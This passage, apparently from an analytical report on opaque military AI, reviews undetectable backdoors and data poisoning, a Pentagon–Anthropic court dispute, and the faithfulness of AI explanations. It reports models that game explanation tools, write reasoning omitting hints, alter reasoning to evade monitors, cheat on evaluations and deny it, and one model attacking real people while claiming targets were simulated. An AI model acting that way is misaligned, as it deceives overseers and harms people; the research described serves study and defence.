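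The broader result applies to any classifier, but it shows only that the tampering is hidden from an inspector who is limited to submitting inputs and reading outputs. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that prove who sent a message. The attacker adds a component that treats part of every input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise it does nothing. An inspector without the attacker's secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the override, so testing with ordinary inputs will never reveal a difference. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is a basic assumption of cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the added component itself, and an inspector who opened the file might well spot it.

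The proof covers only two simple designs when the person checking the model has full access to the weights, the architecture and the training data. Both designs have one hidden layer, whose weights are generated randomly and stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer. The attacker replaces these weights with others that look random but hide a pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then flips the classification. For one design, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which also underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the other, built from the max(0, …) units in the truck example, it would require solving a statistical problem called sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint signal in only a few of many variables.

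This result does not apply to modern image networks and language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts most of them. The attacker also cannot count on being the only one able to use the backdoor, since anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key and reuse it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently do even better than the person who planted the backdoor.

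Later work has extended the guarantee to other networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers models that developers have scrambled with indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too slow for practical use. Choudhary and colleagues also give a proof for their attack on image classifiers. The guarantee from Bogdanov and colleagues is stronger in one respect, because even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell a backdoored version of their networks from a clean one. Unlike a trigger that forces a label, their backdoor lets its owner take any input and make a very different one that the network treats as nearly identical.

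| Proof that holds with full access | Networks covered | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer with random, fixed weights | Far simpler than the networks in use |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Any network that passes through obfuscation | Honest developers must also obfuscate their models |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Standard pre-trained image classifiers | The proof compares the model with a clean copy that has had noise added, not with the original |
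| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random, fixed first layer | The other layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and inputs must be whole numbers |

An ordinary language model, trained and delivered without obfuscation, falls outside all four. So does a backdoor that an outsider plants only by poisoning data with false labels, and in that case the theory favours the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) treats the attacker's poisoned data as a list of inputs, each marked as a trigger or not. Training on this list produces a model that recognises triggers, so a defender with a list of the same length could run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. Therefore, if a rule for recognising triggers is too complex to learn from examples, nobody can plant it through labels either.

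The difficulty is getting the list, because access to the weights doesn't supply examples of the trigger, as Kaneko acknowledges. Defenders mostly get them by attacking their own model or by studying an incident, which in a war may be the destruction of a convoy. Learning what the trigger looks like is also a different task from finding out that a backdoor exists.

These proofs strengthen premise T1 of the tampering claim, that those who field an opaque system cannot tell normal processing from altered processing. An inspector could examine every number in some networks and still find no sign of tampering, so inspection can't be relied on to solve the problem.

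Goldwasser and colleagues therefore look for protection that doesn't depend on detection. A customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. This costs more than ordinary training, and it doesn't suit a customer who is paying for the trainer's expertise as well as the computing. A customer could also add random noise to each input and average the results, which masks small triggers, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger one.

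### Does openness help the attacker more?

Many people in defence would argue, with some reason, that secrecy protects models better than openness. Someone with a copy of the weights can calculate which small changes to an image will lower its score the most, then test a paint scheme thousands of times before using it. *SRAW-Attack* shows how explanation tools can also help an attacker. The researchers used a heatmap, a standard explanation tool, to expose the radar network's dependence on the background and then to design an attack, though a defender could have used the same heatmap to find and fix the flaw.

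Keeping the weights secret makes such attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers fooled a network by sending it queries, and other work in which a single pattern fooled networks of several designs. An enemy can therefore practise on a similar model and hope the attack also works on the real one. The Russian painters may not have practised on any model. Secrecy may also be short-lived at the front, because the enemy may recover the model from a drone that crashes behind its lines.

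Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A company can publish its encryption method and change the key whenever it leaks. But a neural network has no separate key, and if its weights leak, retraining it on the same data may bring back many of the same weaknesses. This is a fair argument for keeping a targeting model's weights from the public.

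A military can keep a model's weights secret from an enemy and still give them to inspectors, under the same secrecy rules that cover its engineers. Withholding the weights from inspectors mainly helps an attacker who has already gained access, because fewer people are then able to notice the tampering. IARPA's programme published sets of deliberately compromised models, with a public leaderboard for detection methods, so that outside researchers could work on the problem without access to any model in operational use.

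### Does it matter that the software is a neural network?

People also hide backdoors in ordinary software, so a poisoned model resembles a familiar computer security problem. In the rule-based tracking system described earlier, a dishonest programmer could add a line that marks any aircraft with a certain code as friendly. Ordinary tests would miss both this line and a neural network's trigger because nobody would think to try the input that activates them.

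A reviewer who finds the added line of code can delete it and be reasonably sure that the exception is gone, but in a neural network the same exception is spread over many weights. Reese and colleagues report that no one has found a way to remove a known trojan cleanly. The available methods reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that nothing remains, and aggressive repairs damage the model's normal performance.

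This advantage of ordinary software is smaller in practice than in theory. Few people read most of a large program, and buyers often receive it in a form nearly as hard to read as a list of weights. A military with clean data might also do better to train a new network than to repair a suspect one.

An intruder may not need to tamper with the neural network. Someone who could reach a model file on a military system might also be able to reach the database beside it, and at Minab a wrong database entry was enough. Changing an entry takes no knowledge of machine learning. Opacity makes some kinds of damage harder to find and undo, but it doesn't give an attacker a new way in.

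The remaining premise, T3, is that no other safeguard catches the alteration. A second sensor or a person watching the video can catch some attempts to fool the model with paint. Poisoned training data is harder to catch, because there was never an unaltered version of the model for a checksum to compare against. Records of where the data came from help most, but they can only point to a suspicious source and can't show that data from a trusted one was clean.

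### What is known from the field

Most public evidence of tampering with military AI in use concerns its inputs. Examples include the striped trucks and the valuable Russian aircraft photographed in 2023 with tyres laid across their wings, which RFE/RL describes as an earlier attempt to conceal the aircraft's pattern. The evidence in both cases consists of photographs and expert opinion, which show that an army is trying to fool recognition software but not how often it succeeds.

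The strongest evidence on backdoors comes from laboratories. Gu and colleagues used traffic signs, Souly and colleagues trained their own language models, and Choudhary and colleagues attacked networks that sort small photographs. Reese and colleagues call the threat real and strategic, but their example of an attacker slipping past a poisoned intrusion detector is hypothetical. The experiments show that the attacks work under the researchers' conditions. They provide little evidence about whether a foreign intelligence service could get poisoned data into a particular targeting model years before a war and still have a working trigger when it began.

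They also don't show that opacity makes adversaries more likely to choose tampering. A planner would weigh a backdoor against paint, jamming, a stolen password or a false entry in a database, most of which give results sooner and are easier to test. But a backdoor could work on every copy of the model at once, and the model's owner might never learn why the drones detected nothing. It is hard to judge from public sources whether any government has found this worth the effort, because an army that discovered a backdoor in its targeting software would have good reasons to keep quiet about it, and an undiscovered backdoor would go unreported.

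## When the suspected manipulator is the supplier: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon publicly labelled Anthropic, one of its own suppliers, a tampering risk. Anthropic's language model Claude ran on classified networks and inside Maven. Officials said they no longer trusted Anthropic and could not rule out a backdoor in a model nobody can read, though they did not say they had found one. Two federal courts then had to decide what it means to manipulate such a system, and they reached opposite results under two similar laws.

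### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

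Anthropic's terms of use allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the system itself would choose a target and launch the strike. In autumn 2025 officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

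Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, or he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that compels companies to supply goods essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Formal designations under two laws followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, emailed him to say they were "very close" to a deal.

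The dispute mixed three questions that require different evidence: whether Anthropic could change a model already running on military systems, whether it could build unwanted behaviour into the next version, and whether limits it had openly declared count as manipulation.

### Reaching a model in use

Michael also wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation Lin reviewed. He warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour mid-operation if it felt someone had crossed its red lines.

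Michael gave two reasons for taking this seriously. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports in the court record identify it as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

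Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing what Michael feared. Once Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot open, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. The weights stay fixed. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The two limits on use were only contractual, with no technical way for Anthropic to enforce them.

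This evidence would normally call for caution because it came from Anthropic's own executives, but the government offered nothing against it, even though the Pentagon and its cloud providers were well placed to contradict it. In his first court declaration, on 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

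Opacity has little to do with this first question, because an investigator could settle most of it without understanding the model's weights. The investigator could list which accounts can write to the servers, check the access logs and compare the model file with the approved copy. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Pentagon had asked before it acted.

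### Building it into the next version

The government then argued that Anthropic could "poison" a future model before delivering it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined in April to suspend the second designation, it asked whether and how Anthropic can affect its models. Anthropic can affect future models because it trains them.

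Anthropic argued that it cannot secretly change the model the Pentagon uses. Each new version of Claude is a separately trained model that replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it before approving it. They give it prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate, and did not claim that its own audit of the existing software had found anything malicious. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, so it could keep the old one while it looked for problems.

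That was a sound basis for ruling against a party that had brought no evidence. It is weaker as a guarantee of security, because ordinary tests can miss a backdoor and fixed weights can still contain one. It was therefore technically reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about future versions, but not about a remote switch.

The government's difficulty was that the same worry applies to every supplier. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only trust set Anthropic apart. Trust matters so much here because poor tests barely change a buyer's initial estimate of the risk, which is a judgement about people. Suppose the buyer starts by estimating a 1 in 1,000 chance that a supplier has planted a backdoor. If its tests would catch nine backdoors in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 10,000. If they would catch only one in ten, the chance is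 still about 9 in 10,000.

Michael thought worse of Anthropic because it insisted on its terms, asked questions about the operation and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A supplier with strong moral views about how customers use its product has a motive for sabotage that an indifferent supplier lacks. But a company planning secret sabotage would be unwise to announce its objections beforehand, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage.

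The government's lawyers had said that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" whatever the contract allowed. She also reasoned that if that were true, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing, and its refusal to sign could not fully explain why the Pentagon acted.

Better evidence could have narrowed this second question. Training records, signed weights and comparisons between versions would have made a hidden change harder to carry out, but none of them could have proved that a future model would be free of hidden changes.

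### Openly declared limits

The answer to the third question depended on the wording of two laws. Congress enacted the first in 2010 because it was concerned that military networks could be attacked through a global technology industry. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
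| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the system | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
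| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin read the first law as aimed at covert acts and hacks. A supplier that openly states its terms and refuses to change them is not an adversary subverting a system.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the second law more broadly in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic had itself said that it trains Claude to follow a set of principles and refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. In the majority's view, that training manipulates how the product functions. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, but held that whether the law applies depends on what the company does, not why. The majority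 had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other law, because bad motive mattered under that law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review, she argued that a catch-all phrase takes its meaning from the words before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so in her view it should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

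The majority has a fair textual point, since Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other. It also has a practical point, because a commander whose software refuses a task at a critical moment is no better off if the refusal was well meant. But The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's rehearing petition quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every developer does that to every model by training it, so this definition doesn't distinguish a supplier that hides a backdoor from one that publishes its limits. The National Law Review adds that the definition could also cover a company able to cut off a customer for not paying, or one that sends out software updates.

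This wider sense of manipulation is also largely outside the tampering claim, because finding a restriction written in a model's contract doesn't require inspecting the model.

Opacity does matter at the edges of a declared limit, because nobody can tell from the weights exactly which requests a model will refuse. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The majority in Washington cited government users' experience of such refusals in support of the Pentagon's fears, while Lin saw an incident that nobody had thought malicious. Officials could measure how often Claude Gov refuses lawful military tasks by giving it a thousand of them and counting the refusals. They would learn how reliable the model is for their purposes,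 but not whether a refusal counts as manipulation in law.

### The same negotiations, read two ways

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, in breach of the First Amendment. Hegseth's announcement had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and Lin thought that officials who feared sabotage would not have kept seeking a deal. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that if the Pentagon had wanted to punish Anthropic for its advocacy, it would hardly have kept seeking the company's business after years of that advocacy. The majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful uses". The two courts were reviewing partly different actions, but the facts about the talks were much the same.

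Both laws require the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued the government could just not buy Claude. The Pentagon answered that this would not cover contractors that build Claude into their own products. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could address that, and found no discussion of alternatives in the record. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system.

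On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. For now Lin's injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force, so contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

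### Who decides what the model is for

Testing could have informed part of the dispute over permitted uses. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons rested on Claude's reliability, and the Pentagon could have run trials to measure how often the model misidentified targets. The two sides would still have had to agree on an acceptable error rate.

The rest of the disagreement was about authority. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, presents the government's argument that the military can't be sure what it can count on if a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Elected officials and the commanders under them, not a software company, answer for military decisions. Anthropic accepted that such decisions belong to the military, but not that a supplier must sell its product for every lawful purpose, particularly where the supplier thinks the law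 is out of date.

Even a complete account of every weight in Claude would not have settled whether Hegseth or Amodei should decide. Neither court had to say that the Pentagon must use a product on terms it rejects, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

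## What an explanation tells an operator

Software can show only small explanations on an operator's screen, such as a coloured patch on an image, a few numbers or a paragraph of text. Under premises M1 and M2 of the remedy claim, these explanations must be faithful, meaning that they report what actually caused the output, and must improve operators' decisions. An explanation can be faithful but too technical to help anyone, or very persuasive despite being unfaithful.

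### What might appear on the screen

Suppose a simplified classifier takes in the heat and the shape of an object beside a road and gives it a score of 0.9 for "vehicle". The operator might see any of these:

| Explanation | On the screen | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted image region | The front of the object in red | What it was about that area that mattered |
| Feature scores | Heat 0.35, shape 0.45 | How the cues work together, and whether they are genuine |
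| Counterfactual | "Without the heat, the label would be 'not a vehicle'" | Other changes that would have the same effect |
| Confidence figure | 90% | Any reason at all |
| Source data | The video frame, the heat reading, the object's recent movements | How the model used them |
| Written reasoning | "The outline and the warm engine suggest a truck" | Anything that affected the output but not the text |

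Software usually makes a highlighted image, or saliency map, by calculating how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colouring the pixels with the largest effect. The three-pixel unit described earlier, with weights of 1.5, −2.0 and 0.5, shows one weakness of this method. While the unit is active, the second pixel gets the strongest colour because its weight is the largest in size. If that pixel brightens enough to switch the unit off, a slight change to any of the three pixels makes no difference, so the map goes blank even though the second pixel is the reason the unit is off.

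A confidence figure is the system's score shown as a percentage. It gives no reason for the output, but it comes closest to what the operator wants to know, which is how likely the system is to be right. To be useful for this, the figure has to be calibrated, meaning that in tests under similar conditions, outputs marked 90 per cent turn out right about nine times in ten. If a vehicle is painted in a pattern that was not in the tests, the figure could be high or low, and the operator could learn little from it.

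Source data doesn't explain the model, but it lets the operator form a separate judgement, as in the second Israeli experiment.

### Dividing a score between cues

Feature scores divide credit for the output among the input cues. The usual way to calculate them comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members, and explanation software treats the cues as the members and the rise in the output score as the winnings.

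The vehicle classifier gives these scores:

| Cues present | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Heat only | 0.4 |
| Shape only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The Shapley value of cue i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of cues that does not include i. There are n cues in all, |S| is the number in the group, and v(S) is the score when only those cues are present. The second bracket is what cue i adds to the group. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the cues in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average amount that a cue adds, over every order in which the cues could arrive.

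Two cues can be added in only two orders. Heat adds 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it comes after shape, so its value is the average, 0.35. Shape adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after heat, so its value is 0.45. The two values sum to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

An operator who suspects that the heat comes from a campfire might subtract 0.35 from 0.9 and expect a score of 0.55 without it. The actual score is 0.5, so the guess is close. But very different classifiers can produce the same feature scores. If heat alone scored 0.1 and shape alone 0.2, the feature scores would still be 0.35 and 0.45, but the classifier's score without heat would fall to 0.2. If heat alone scored 0.75 and shape alone 0.85, the feature scores would again be the same, but the classifier's score would fall only to 0.85.

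A counterfactual would separate these cases, because software finds it by searching for a small change to the input that changes the output. If the screen shows "vehicle" for any score above 0.6, removing either the heat or the shape removes the label in the original classifier. An operator who sees only one of these counterfactuals may think the other cue is safe to rely on. Some counterfactuals are also physically impossible. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the drone intrusion study, restricted theirs to values that occurred in the training data, and their interface indicated when no valid one was available.

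Neither feature scores nor counterfactuals show whether the cues were genuine. If an enemy builds a truck out of plywood and puts a heater under the bonnet, the classifier receives the same heat and shape as from a real truck. It gives the same score of 0.9, and the explanation lists the same contributions of 0.35 and 0.45. The explanation is faithful, because heat and shape did cause the score.

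In real systems, software can't simply remove a cue such as shape from an image. It has to replace the cue, often with data from other examples, and the choice of replacement affects the result. The number of groups also doubles with every added cue. Twenty cues make more than a million groups, so many tools estimate the values from a sample of them.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

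One way to test feature scores is to remove the cues they rank highest and see whether the output falls. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the top-ranked feature with values from the training data, then the top two, and so on up to five, and averaged the falls in predicted probability. For the vehicle classifier, removing shape lowers the probability by 0.5 and removing both shape and heat lowers it by 0.8, an average of 0.65. A mistaken explanation that ranked heat first would average (0.4 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.60. Because these averages are so close, the test is better at exposing an explanation full of irrelevant cues than one that has the right cues in the wrong order.

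In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a harsher test for highlighted images. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Plain gradient maps, described above, did change, and so did those from a method called Grad-CAM. But two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, still produced much the same picture after the researchers had scrambled the higher layers. Their maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which simple software can do without a neural network. An operator who saw a neat outline of a truck could easily take it for evidence that the network had recognised one.

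Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of these results may come from the choice of images and tasks, not from the methods. They concluded that this test can't determine whether the maps are faithful.

A later experiment is more worrying for anyone who hopes to find tampering this way. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and three colleagues trained networks to depend on artificial signals unrelated to the task, then checked whether explanations revealed this. The methods did poorly when the user did not already know what to look for, especially with signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Someone searching for a hidden trigger does not know what to look for either. Feature attribution also sometimes pointed to a signal that the network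 did not use.

Unlike those networks, the models that Dylan Slack and colleagues built for *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) had a defence against inspection. LIME and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, are two widely used tools for producing feature scores. Both can work by running a model on many altered copies of an input and measuring how the output changes. These copies often combine features in ways that real data do not, so a model can be trained to detect them. Slack and colleagues' model judged real people, such as criminal defendants in one dataset, entirely by race. When an input looked like an altered copy, the model used a harmless feature instead. The tool then reported that feature as the reason for decisions that depended on race. The method worked more thoroughly on LIME than on SHAP.

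A supplier could use the same trick to conceal that a vehicle classifier depends on something it should not. The trick resembles a backdoor, except that inspecting the classifier triggers the change in its behaviour.

Researchers have since extended both the attack and the defence. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and others trained models that seemed fair when software searched for counterfactuals from the original input but gave very different results when that input was changed slightly. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023), Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer showed that a defender can often detect a model that treats an explanation tool's test copies differently from real inputs, and can then correct the explanation. An army would have to run this check before deployment, because an operator can't run it from the screen.

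### A language model's account of its reasoning

Written reasoning has one advantage over a saliency map, which is that it can influence the model's answer. Software draws the map after the model has finished, but a language model writes its reasoning before its answer, and each new piece of text depends on the text before it. However, other factors can also influence the answer, through activations that never appear as text.

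In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint, the models often wrote false justifications that left the hint out. An AI-written intelligence summary could similarly follow a phrase that an enemy had planted in one report, then give plausible reasons drawn from the other reports.

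This test may be too strict. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps even when the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures.

Both models in the hint experiment are old, and newer models need written reasoning less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

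*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and the result may not carry over from maths to weighing intelligence. But many of the judgements in a targeting file would take an analyst less than 40 minutes, and if a model can reach such a judgement without writing, the text it produces may have little to do with how it reached that judgement.

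Models have also become better at altering their written reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models could barely control it, and took this as good news for monitoring. GPT-6 Astra has since followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases where the text was 750 to 1,250 fragments long. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives comparable figures of 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. AISI found that models still struggle to leave something out over tens of thousands of words. It tested them under explicit instructions, and has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use.

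OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, investigates the causes of both trends. ("Chain of thought" is the usual name for written reasoning.) Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without writing out their reasoning, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can both improve a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, so an army can't count on the next version to fix the problem.

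Reading a model's reasoning can still help a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that a monitor with access to the reasoning did better in practical settings than one that saw only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning usually helped more. But Exame reports a simulated security exercise in which a monitor did worse with the reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of them when it had only the log of actions, and 51 per cent when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the reason for this nor the number of records.

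Perhaps the reasoning contained excuses that the checker accepted. AISI has recorded such excuses in another model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which tried to attack real people unconnected with its task during a security test in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulation. The model frequently wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An officer who read only the reasoning would have found an argument that nobody could get hurt.

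Questioning a model afterwards is also a weak safeguard. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that five leading models tested by AISI all broke the rules of their tasks. When asked, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI mentioned military decision-making as a field in which unintended actions could have severe consequences.

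Further training might make written reasoning more useful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model for reasoning that helps a reader predict its output. This worked on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from other models. Reasoning can be informative in this sense without being faithful, because a reader can also predict an answer from a made-up justification for it.

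Many operators would not see the model's raw reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies provide, found that OpenAI returned only summaries of the reasoning, and that several of Anthropic's newest models left the reasoning out unless the customer changed a setting. These are commercial products, and a military buyer could require more in its contract. An officer who sees only a summary has to trust both that the summary matches the reasoning and that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

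### Whether people decide better with explanations

From 2017 to 2021 the explainable AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded eleven research teams to develop systems that users could understand, trust appropriately and manage. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*, a retrospective by David Gunning and colleagues (2021), reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Participants preferred answers with explanations to answers alone, and explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. But the effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse, and no single kind of explanation suited every user and task.

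Later reviews are less encouraging. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People with an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people with no help. In data from 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people who had the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. Haag found no significant difference between feature scores, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar past cases.

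An average like this can hide two opposite effects, because a person can score better by accepting more right answers or by rejecting more wrong ones. The drone intrusion study makes it possible to separate the two. Its published rates of agreement and accuracy imply these averages per person, if rejecting a wrong verdict always counted as a correct decision:

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
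| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right verdicts accepted, out of 14 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected, out of 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The whole gain in accuracy came from people accepting correct verdicts more often. Dashboard users caught no more errors than people who saw only the verdict, and chatbot users caught fewer. This result seems more favorable to the dashboard than the steep fall in its users' relative self-reliance (RSR), but RSR doesn't count people who first accepted a wrong verdict and then rejected it after reading the charts.

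Both groups had the same four tools: feature scores, counterfactuals, charts of how each feature generally affects the result, and a way to change a value and see how the output changed. The chatbot, which ran on the open-weight model Llama 3.1, presented the results in fluent prose. Participants rated it slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90). Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the fluent prose made it easier to accept the AI's advice without checking, while the dashboard's raw data encouraged people to look more closely.

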